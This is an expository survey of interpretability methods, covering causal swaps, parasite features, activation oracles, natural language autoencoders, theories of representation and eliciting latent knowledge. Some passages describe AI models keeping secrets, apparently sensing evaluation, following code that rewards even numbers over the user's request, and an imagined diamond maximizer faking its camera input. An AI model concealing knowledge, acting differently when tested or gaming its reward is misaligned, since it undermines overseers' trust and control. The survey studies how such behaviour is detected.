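Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three neurons. The network receives a number $x$, sets its neurons to $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third, so the output equals $x$. Neuron 1 is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that changing it would affect the output but it is always 0. Only neuron 3 carries $x$ to the output. The table shows the results when we run the network on $x = 3$ and swap in values from a run on $x = 7$.

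| Swapped from the run on 7 | Neurons after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (7, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (7, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Neuron 3 | (3, 0, 7) | 7 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (5, 2, 3) | 7 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0) | (5, −2, 3) | −1 |

Swapping along (1, 1, 0) has the same effect on the output as swapping neuron 3, though it doesn't change neuron 3. The difference between the two runs comes entirely from neuron 1, but the swap spreads it over neurons 1 and 2 and so switches on neuron 2. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries the number.

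Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming the recipient. Earlier work had shown that attention heads (the units that move information between positions) in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about where the repeated name first appeared, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them but seemed to contribute little. Swapping its whole activation strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but swapping only the part along a single direction, which Makelov and colleagues found with DAS, removed 46.7% of the original preference.

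The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything downstream. When Makelov and colleagues deleted the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test easily, going from 140.7% to only 127.5%. (A figure above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.)

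Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that everyone would want to keep. They attributed the illusions reported in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Part of the disagreement is about coordinates, because a network may write a variable along a direction that later layers read only partly. A true representation can therefore have a component that no later layer reads.

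The small network supports this objection. In the coordinates (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and neuron 3, its output is $x - x + x$. We could equally say that neuron 3 carries the number and the other two terms cancel, or that (1, 1, 0) carries it and the remaining terms cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this example, but they think it is real in GPT-2. Otherwise, they argue, nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain a pair of signals that exactly cancel, which they find implausible.

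Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned the cancellation into a general test. If perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ together span an activation, then to a first approximation

$$G = e(d_1) + e(d_2) + \dots + e(d_n),$$

where $G$ is the effect of swapping the whole activation and $e(d_i)$ is the effect of swapping along one direction. In the table, the two diagonal directions change the output by +4 and −4, and swapping neurons 1 and 2 together changes it by 0. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest pushes the other way.

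DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a learned direction just before the output changed the model's verdict on film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the full replacement instead, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across 14 models. But a direction with an excess effect isn't necessarily worthless. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for swapping the whole residual stream.

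The swap along (1, 1, 0) also sets neuron 2 to 2, a value it never takes on any input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions also push activations outside their normal range. The paper calls this divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the claim under test, for instance because the change doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it opens a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Penalizing divergence along the directions that affect the output reduced both kinds, but only in simple settings. The paper offers no general way to tell the two kinds apart.

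### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a misleading swap doesn't need a dormant direction. They start with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly makes English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so it continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". They add one neuron to the model, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. Nothing in the model uses the new neuron's output, so the model behaves exactly as before.

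Suppose the model stores the subject's grammatical number along another direction, with −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. The man's sentence is then at (−1, −0.5) and the woman's at (1, −0.5). If we give the man's sentence the woman's value along the direction halfway between the two axes, the difference of 2 in gender adds 1 to each coordinate. This moves the man's sentence to (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". Using the value from another man's sentence changes nothing. The model therefore passes a test for the absurd rule that a subject's gender decides whether the verb is plural.

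Sutter and colleagues call the gender axis a discriminative direction because it separates inputs by some property. They call the number axis a steering direction because moving far enough along it changes the output predictably. A parasite feature combines the two even though the network doesn't connect them. In this example, the model uses the steering direction all the time, and its value is 0.5 for any plural subject, so a search for unusual values along that direction would find nothing unusual.

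Their theorem says when a linear map can do this. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, but a general linear map can read along one direction, $r$, and write along another, $w$:

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w.$$

To build a parasite from perpendicular directions, we set $r$ to the discriminative direction and $w$ to the same direction plus $\lambda$ times the steering direction. The multiplier has to satisfy

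$$\frac{M + \theta}{2D} < \lambda < \frac{g}{s}.$$

Here the two groups of inputs lie beyond $+D$ and $-D$ on the discriminative axis, and values within a group differ by at most $s$. On the steering axis, the output is fixed beyond $+\theta$ and $-\theta$, and every activation lies within $M$ of zero and at least $g$ from each threshold. The lower limit ensures that a swap between groups always crosses the threshold, and the upper limit ensures that a swap within a group never does.

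If gender values have magnitudes between 1 and 1.2, and number values are ±0.5 with thresholds at ±0.1, any multiplier between 0.3 and 2 works. The inequality does not depend on what the two directions mean. A similar theorem covers rotations, but its conditions are stricter. A rotation can't amplify a difference, so the groups must be further apart on the discriminative axis than the steering axis requires ($D > M + \theta$).

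Real models already have directions that separate inputs by gender, so no one needs to add a neuron. Sutter and colleagues looked for the absurd rule in Pythia 1B using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation and then applies a linear map to the first two coordinates. They then swapped the first of these coordinates, which made feminine subjects produce plural verbs on sentences held out from training, with strong effects across many layers. Rotations alone had weaker effects in Pythia 1B but matched the more flexible map in GPT-2 Medium, where each kind of map multiplied the odds of a plural verb by about 12 at its best layer.

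Another test used the topic of a sentence to control how Llama 3.1 8B judged its sentiment. After a swap from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", the model became more likely to judge the same praise of a concert as negative. On average, such swaps raised the odds of the target answer over the alternative about 37-fold. This map was less clean, because swaps within a topic also changed the odds.

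### The carry in Llama

It is more plausible that a model uses a carry to add numbers than that gender makes English verbs plural. Rotations had failed to find a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the model gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. With the slightly more flexible map, at least 96.6% of carry swaps at layer 20 succeeded on new problems, which would count as finding the carry by the usual standard.

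Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace that contains the supposed carry, and the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the loss was slightly larger than chance would explain but still tiny. If the model had relied on that subspace alone to determine whether to carry, removing it would have forced the model to treat all sums alike and get at least 45% of them wrong, since 45% of random sums carry.

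A swap can therefore succeed even if the model doesn't use the swapped subspace when it adds normally. However, language models sometimes compensate when a component is missing, and the model may keep another copy of the carry elsewhere. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge the possibility of compensation and say that their result doesn't rule out a carry stored in a non-linear form.

They also trained the map to find a "carry" worth a number other than 10, such as one worth 3, so that swapping it out of 27 + 64 would give 88. They succeeded for every value from 1 to 9, again in at least 96.6% of cases. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 3, so these features must be parasites. The feature worth 10 is likely a parasite too, but this isn't proof, because a model with a real carry could also have directions that raise or lower its answer by 3, and a flexible map could connect those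 directions to the carry.

The layer is another reason for doubt. In their study of months and weekdays, Feucht and colleagues found that this model does most of its adding in layer 18. If ordinary sums work the same way, the model has already used any carry by layer 20, so an intervention there that changes the answer by 10 would change the finished sum.

It is harder to say exactly when two directions are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues offer two signs that they think are normally enough. The two properties may be unrelated in the data, as gender and verb number are, or moving along one direction may not change the effect of the other. The first sign doesn't help with the carry, because the carry affects the answer to a sum. The case against the carry therefore depends on the experiments, especially the one that removed the subspace.

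### Several algorithms for one network

Even without parasites, a successful causal test may not identify a single algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that different parts of a network can reproduce the same behaviour, that one part can have several interpretations, and that several algorithms can pass causal tests on the same network. One algorithm can also match several subspaces.

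Some of this is harmless. The six-neuron network from the section on causal abstraction carries out the schoolbook algorithm, using two neurons to hold the carry. If we group its first five neurons as "the ones sum", it also carries out the simpler algorithm $10T + S$. Copying the values of all five from the run on 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64 gives 89, as that algorithm predicts. Both descriptions are correct, but the simpler one leaves out a step.

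Two descriptions of a network become a problem when they disagree about what would happen if part of it broke. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. That would be enough for some engineering purposes, but it would also admit parasites, which do give control. A stricter alternative requires an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Parasites would remain a problem even if every search had only one possible alignment as its answer, because that alignment could still join unrelated directions.

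One can sometimes compare two networks without choosing a candidate algorithm for either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the task. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If not, the two networks probably use the same algorithm.

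The researchers tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the networks from six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of networks averaged 0.43 when both sorted and 0.01 when one sorted and the other counted. For language models given the task of naming the recipient, the scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This method could show that an explanation of a small model also applies to a large one, but that explanation still has to be right for the small model.

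### Checks on a successful swap

| Check | Failure it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only rotations or linear maps | A flexible map that solves the task itself | Parasites |
| Repeat the search on an untrained network | A map that needs nothing the network has learned | Parasites built from directions that training created |
| Test on new kinds of input | A map that has memorised its examples | Parasites whose two directions still work there |
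| Compare with swapping the whole activation | An effect that the rest of the activation normally cancels | Cases where the two swaps should give different answers |
| Remove the subspace | A subspace that the network doesn't need | Backup copies, which can make a real variable look unused |
| Plot the output across the subspace | Inputs that differ along one direction while the output depends on another | Features with too many dimensions to plot |
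| Calculate confidence intervals | Lucky or selectively reported scores | Anything that goes wrong consistently |

Comparing the result with a full swap would expose the gender rule. Both sentences take "is", so copying the woman's entire activation into the man's sentence should leave the verb singular, and any shift towards "are" comes from the learned direction. The comparison works less well for the carry, because a full swap from 18 + 11 should give 29, while swapping only the carry should give 81.

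Sutter and colleagues used plots to diagnose parasites. They moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional subspace, let the model continue from each point, and coloured the point by how the output changed. For the carry, sums that carry and sums that don't formed two groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay along the other diagonal. In a plot for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular sentences lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences lay in the region that produces plural verbs. A real carry variable should give a similar plot, with the sums that carry already in the region where the model adds 10.

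Statistical guarantees address a more ordinary problem. If a score is the average of $n$ independent swaps, Asiaee notes that it will be within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

A researcher needs 738 swaps to be 95% sure of a score to within five percentage points, and about 18,400 to be sure of it to within one point. The formula assumes that the researcher chose $n$ in advance. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. If the researcher tries 30 layers and reports the best one, they can allow for this by dividing $\delta$ by 30.

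The guarantee applies only to the kind of swap the researcher sampled. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original in 99% of tests. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a score from identifying the network's causal structure, and offers guarantees only for the estimate. With enough swaps, both the carry feature in Llama and the "carry" worth 3 would be certified as highly accurate.

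## What an internal variable stands for

What a variable represents can remain unclear even after it passes every check on a swap. For instance, the activations of Qwen3-4B could hold an ordinary carry that is sometimes wrong, or a continuous carry potential that later layers sometimes round the wrong way. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which here is a pattern of activations, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. The methods described so far are better at finding vehicles than at determining content.

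### Information, use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science to language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

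Researchers can use a probe to test whether a system contains information about a property. To test whether the system uses that information, they remove it and nothing else, as amnesic probing tries to do, and check whether the system does its task worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the property, so Harding requires the edit to reduce the certainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Leaving other information intact is harder, because one activation carries information about many properties.

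Whether a representation can be wrong matters because people often want to explain a model's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the mistake by saying BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent a word as a verb when it is a noun. A researcher could test it by changing that activation to represent a noun, which should make BERT accept the sentence.

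*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves error off the list on the grounds that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its own purposes. But any theory of content has to leave room for error. The philosopher Fred Dretske used "information" to mean something that must be true, so a state can carry the information that it is raining only if it is raining. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something always required carrying information in this sense, nothing could misrepresent. A looser notion based on correlation allows for error but makes it hard to say which cases are errors.

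### Horses, and cows on dark nights

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty, called the disjunction problem, well known in the 1980s. Suppose a state fires when an animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. Intuitively, the state means "horse" and is wrong about the cow, but it could also mean "horse or cow on a dark night" and be right both times. If the state has fired for 90 horses and 10 cows in the dark, "horse" makes it right 90% of the time and the longer reading makes it right every time. So if we choose whichever meaning best fits the correlations, we will always turn mistakes into part of the meaning.

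The carry raises the same problem. A network's carry state might also turn on for some sums whose ones digits add up to 9, such as 15 + 24. The state could then mean "carry" and sometimes be wrong, or it could mean "the ones digits add up to at least 9". Copying the state from 15 + 24 into 41 + 32 changes the answer from 73 to 83, but this fits both readings because the later layers add 10 whenever the state is on.

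The network's task gives us a reason to choose between "carry" and "ones sum of at least 9" as descriptions of the state. When the network adds 15 + 24, the state makes it answer 49 instead of 39. Harding counts a state as incorrect if it leads later layers to process an input as though the input had a property it lacks. Here they process the sum as though it carried, so the answer is wrong. "Ones sum of at least 9" describes when the state fires but doesn't explain the error.

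Teleological theories of content develop this idea by explaining what a state represents in terms of what it is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because natural selection preserved hearts for their pumping. Similarly, if the horse detector persisted because it helped the animal's ancestors respond to horses, its response to cows is a by-product. The philosopher Nicholas Shea explains many representations as internal states that stand in useful relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact to perform a function. He includes natural selection and learning among the processes that produce such systems.

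Theorists disagree about some cases even when the function is known. Harding notes that if the detector is working normally and the light is just bad, some theorists would deny that the state misrepresents anything.

### What training selects for

The states of a neural network most obviously get their functions from training. Suppose we train an image classifier on pictures that include cows in the dark, correctly labelled "cow". Whenever the horse state fires for one of them, the loss tends to rise, and training adjusts the weights to prevent it. This supports reading the state's content as "horse" rather than "horse or cow in the dark". If the training data contain no cows in the dark, both readings fit equally well, and we can't use the training history to choose between them. If the labellers also mistook cows in the dark for horses, training rewarded that mistake, and the state's function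 may be to detect whatever a labeller would call a horse.

Language models are closer to this last case, because their first stage of training rewards them for predicting what people write, including what people get wrong. (The human simulator problem, explained in the next section, starts from this difference.) Harding adds that developers then tune the models with other objectives, so a single state may exist because of several tasks. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt can give a state a new function. Developers also discard unsuccessful models, which is another kind of selection.

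Harding avoids the question by letting the researcher specify the task. *Representation in large language models* accepts this for practical work but not for a general theory of representation. It seems good enough for experiments, provided that researchers say which task they mean, since a state could represent popular opinion well but the truth badly.

### Labels written by language models

A dictionary for a large model has too many features for people to interpret by hand, so researchers often have a language model label each feature from the inputs that activate it most. They can score a label by how well it predicts where the feature activates. They can also amplify the feature and check whether the network's output changes as the label implies. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects interpreting a feature by what activates it with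 philosophical theories based on information, and interpreting it by its effect on the output with theories based on use.

The disjunction problem shows how the scores can favour different labels. Suppose that, among 1,000 pictures, a feature fires only for 90 horses and 10 cows in the dark. The label "horse" predicts its activity correctly for 990 pictures, and "horse or cow in the dark" does so for all 1,000. Scoring by prediction therefore favours the second label, under which the feature never makes a mistake. But if amplifying the feature makes the network write about saddles and stables, scoring by steering favours "horse". The pictures that activate the feature most strongly may also all show horses, in which case the model that writes the label would receive no pictures of the cows.

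A good prediction score is weak evidence, since features from networks with random weights often score nearly as well as features from trained networks. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies that found explanations unreliable, including explanations of single neurons.

### Decoders that answer questions

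Other researchers train a language model to read whole activations and answer questions about them. Alexander Pan and co-authors introduced one such method, LatentQA, in 2024. They give a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. A second model, the decoder, learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations. The researchers know the right answers because they wrote the instruction.

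Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. They added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and a task in which the decoder predicts up to 20 tokens of text before or after the recorded activations. This made about a million examples in total. Each decoder, or activation oracle, starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the second layer, the researchers change the placeholder's vector $h$ to

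$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $v$ is the activation to be read. Rescaling $v$ to the length of $h$ lets the oracle accept activations from different layers.

The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models each gave clues to a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. The oracles had never been trained on activations from models with secrets, so this is good evidence of a general skill. However, they often answer even when they have little basis for an answer, because nothing in their training teaches them to express doubt.

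Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced invented and vague answers by improving the training questions, supplying activations from several layers and injecting them more strongly. They also tested filtering answers by agreement. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers per item and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items had one. The filter removes unstable guesses, but not mistakes the oracle makes every time.

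An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it isn't there. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle recovered the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding that same word. Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it.

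### Reading or guessing

A decoder is itself a language model, so it can answer correctly from its own training without using any information from the model it is supposed to read. Li and colleagues compared decoders with the same language model given only the original text, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. For Llama 3.1, a decoder trained with LatentQA averaged 64%, and so did the text-only model. A decoder might also recover the text from the activations and answer from that. When Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text, answers based on its reconstructions were about as accurate as the decoder's on most of the tasks.

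One experiment separated the decoder's knowledge from the target model's by teaching the target model about people who don't exist. When a person's attributes fitted the stereotypes attached to their name, the decoder named their country of origin 72% of the time. This rate fell to 3% when the attributes were shuffled. When both the people and their attributes were pure fantasy, the decoder scored zero on everything.

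They then reversed the test by teaching the fantasy facts to the decoder but not to the target. A faithful decoder would have found no such facts in the target, but this one still gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time.

Decoders with broader training do somewhat better. On a shuffled set of this kind, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles averaged about 14% accuracy for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned open models could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles extracted some information from the activations but missed most of what the models had learned.

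### Explanations that must rebuild the activation

Training on questions requires known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic removed that requirement by training two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into an explanation $z$, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. Training minimises

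$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Both models first learn from summaries written by Claude, since without this start some early runs produced garbled text. The finished reconstructors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

One test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanations mentioned a rabbit before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line. The researchers edited an explanation to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With enough steering, the couplet often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. This shows that the explanation captured something that affects the output.

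Many of the details in these explanations are wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released and found that between 76% and 93% of the assertions in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an explanation for it offered three other names. Still, a model that saw only the explanations picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

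An unsupported claim can still be true, since a model's plan to write "rabbit" wouldn't appear in the source text, but this doesn't explain invented names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They saw little change in the rate of false claims during training. Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

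Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of whether an explanation is true. A false description can still identify its target, as when "the man in the red coat" picks out the right person even though his coat is orange. On the teleological theories, training gives an explanation the function of identifying an activation, and a false explanation can perform that function.

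In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a model scored the correct explanation of an activation higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored the correct explanation higher than fluent alternatives with one, two or four falsified claims only 56% to 64% of the time.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. On artificial data, where the truth was known exactly, Dingeto also found that the verbalizer used private codes, which were false wording that its own reconstructor had learned to rely on but a separately trained one mostly could not use.

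In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. This made the checkable claims in the explanations substantially more accurate, but when they did it throughout training, the explanations became vague.

They also found the best evidence that such explanations can add to what a model will report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, it was more accurate when given explanations of its own activations than when given the text. A much stronger model was even more accurate from the text alone, so a capable enough reader could get the information without the explanations.

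### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Knowing that a feature stands for "horse" doesn't tell us what the system takes to be true about horses. Chalmers calls for propositional interpretability, which would identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards propositions, which are things that can be true or false. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, because it could believe that a war has started, want a war to start, or merely suppose it in order to work out the consequences.

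A thermostat shows how two attitudes can have the same kind of content. It holds a reading, say 60 degrees, and a target, say 70, so the heating is on. If we overwrite the reading with 75, the heating stops. If we overwrite the target with 75 instead, the heating continues. A probe could find both numbers, but only their different effects show which is the thermostat's version of a belief and which is its goal. (Chalmers uses "generalized" attitudes for such cases, so as not to assume that the system has a mind.)

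Existing methods cover only part of this. Researchers have edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a model edited this way generates advice to fly to Rome to see it. But Chalmers notes that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't produce "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit has not changed a belief in the full sense. Probes can recover propositions about where Othello discs are, and a more flexible set of probes can identify which person in a text lives in which country. But someone must still choose the kinds of proposition in advance, and the probes don't distinguish beliefs from goals.

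Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Explanations in words come closest to this format, since they can express any proposition and attitude. But a sentence about what a model believes is harder to check than a sentence about the text it read.

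Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They couldn't observe the belief, so they changed things that ought to affect it. Explanations mentioned a test more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test changed the frequency of these mentions in the expected direction. When they made the test prompts more realistic, the frequency stayed the same or fell. This is reasonable evidence that the explanations track something like the belief, although the researchers warn that the frequency doesn't show how strong the belief is.

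Goals are harder to establish. In another of their experiments, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often. A belief about the reward and a goal of obtaining it would explain this. But the model may instead have treated the code as an instruction about which numbers to give. The edit would then have changed the model's interpretation of that instruction, and the result would not be evidence of a goal of obtaining reward.

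## Translating one system's variables into another's

Someone who knows what each of a system's variables stands for must still state goals and questions in terms of those variables, which may change as the system learns. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explores this difficulty through an imaginary agent called the diamond maximizer. The agent's only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

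### The diamond maximizer

It seems easy to define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei could build an agent whose world model lists atoms, each with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bound to. If carbon is type 6, the agent's goal would be to maximise the number of type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

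If the agent learns nuclear physics and switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, nothing in the new model has type 6, so the count is zero whatever the agent does. A person would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody had proposed a candidate formula for it.

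Preventing the switch by limiting the agent to universes made of indivisible atoms doesn't help. The simplest such universe that fits the experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours. Rewarding it for seeing pictures of diamonds would fail too, because it could put pictures in front of its camera.

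Even a sensible translation leaves some decisions open. Nuclei with six protons include carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The original goal doesn't specify whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some parts of a human mind but not others.

A real agent would probably face the problem long before it discovered new physics. It would represent a wing as a shape when designing an aircraft and as atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time. Even programmers who know exactly what diamonds are may not know where the agent's model represents them.

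### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center posed the related problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a system to report what it knows, even about things people can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that this is impossible, and gives the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from a weather report. Its developers can check its answers about rainfall and temperature because they have measurements of both. They have no measurement of whether the sun was shining, so their feedback can't directly reflect it.

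Suppose we train a small network, called a reporter, to read the diamond maximizer's activations and answer the question "Is there a diamond in the box?" People provide the training labels by looking at photographs of the box. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the Center's distinction between two reporters that this training might produce: a direct translator, which reports what the agent internally represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence. If the box contains cut glass that looks like diamond, and the agent internally represents it as glass, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

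If the labels are correct in all 1,000 training cases, the direct translator and the human simulator both score 100%, and the labels don't determine which one we get. If the labellers mistook glass for diamond in 20 cases, the direct translator scores 98% and the human simulator still scores 100%, so training favours the simulator. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't change this. Better cameras would reduce mistakes, but the two reporters would still differ on whatever people couldn't see.

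Some evidence suggests that models have knowledge that could be elicited. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that probes trained without labels can find directions related to truth. The paper proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and asking it in deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But if no ideal evaluator is available during training, the model has to extrapolate, and it might learn to simulate a person with a slightly better camera instead of reporting everything it knows.

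A direct translator also requires the agent's model to have a variable from which "diamond" could be worked out. Without one, no reporter can answer the question honestly.

### When translation is guaranteed

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its variables can be expressed in terms of another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who both observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The agents assign the same probability to every combination of observations but explain the observations with different latent variables, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$.

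Each agent's latent must satisfy a condition called mediation, which requires the two parts to be conditionally independent given the latent. In other words, the latent accounts for everything that one part reveals about the other. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. She has this guarantee if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to recover it:

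$$\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent. For example, suppose two copies of the same newspaper each have their own random smudges. We can recover the printed text from either copy. Once we know the text, the smudges on one copy give no information about the other, so the text is a natural latent. Bob might instead think about the arrangement of metal type at the printing works, but we can work out the text from that arrangement too.

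The general argument takes four steps:

1. Fix Bob's latent at one of its values. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent.
2. $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are therefore independent too, because each depends on only one part.
3. By redundancy, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal.
4. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary. If each were 0 or 1 with equal probability, for instance, independence would make them differ half of the time.

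So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's latent has only one possible value, which makes it a function of his.

Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's only if hers satisfies redundancy, meaning that it is a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because $X_1$ can't vary once it is known and so is trivially independent of $X_2$. For the same reason, he could use $X_2$. Alice's latent must be a function of his in both cases.

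The guarantee holds in only one direction because Bob's latent may contain information that Alice's lacks. But if both agents use natural latents over the same two parts, each latent determines the other.

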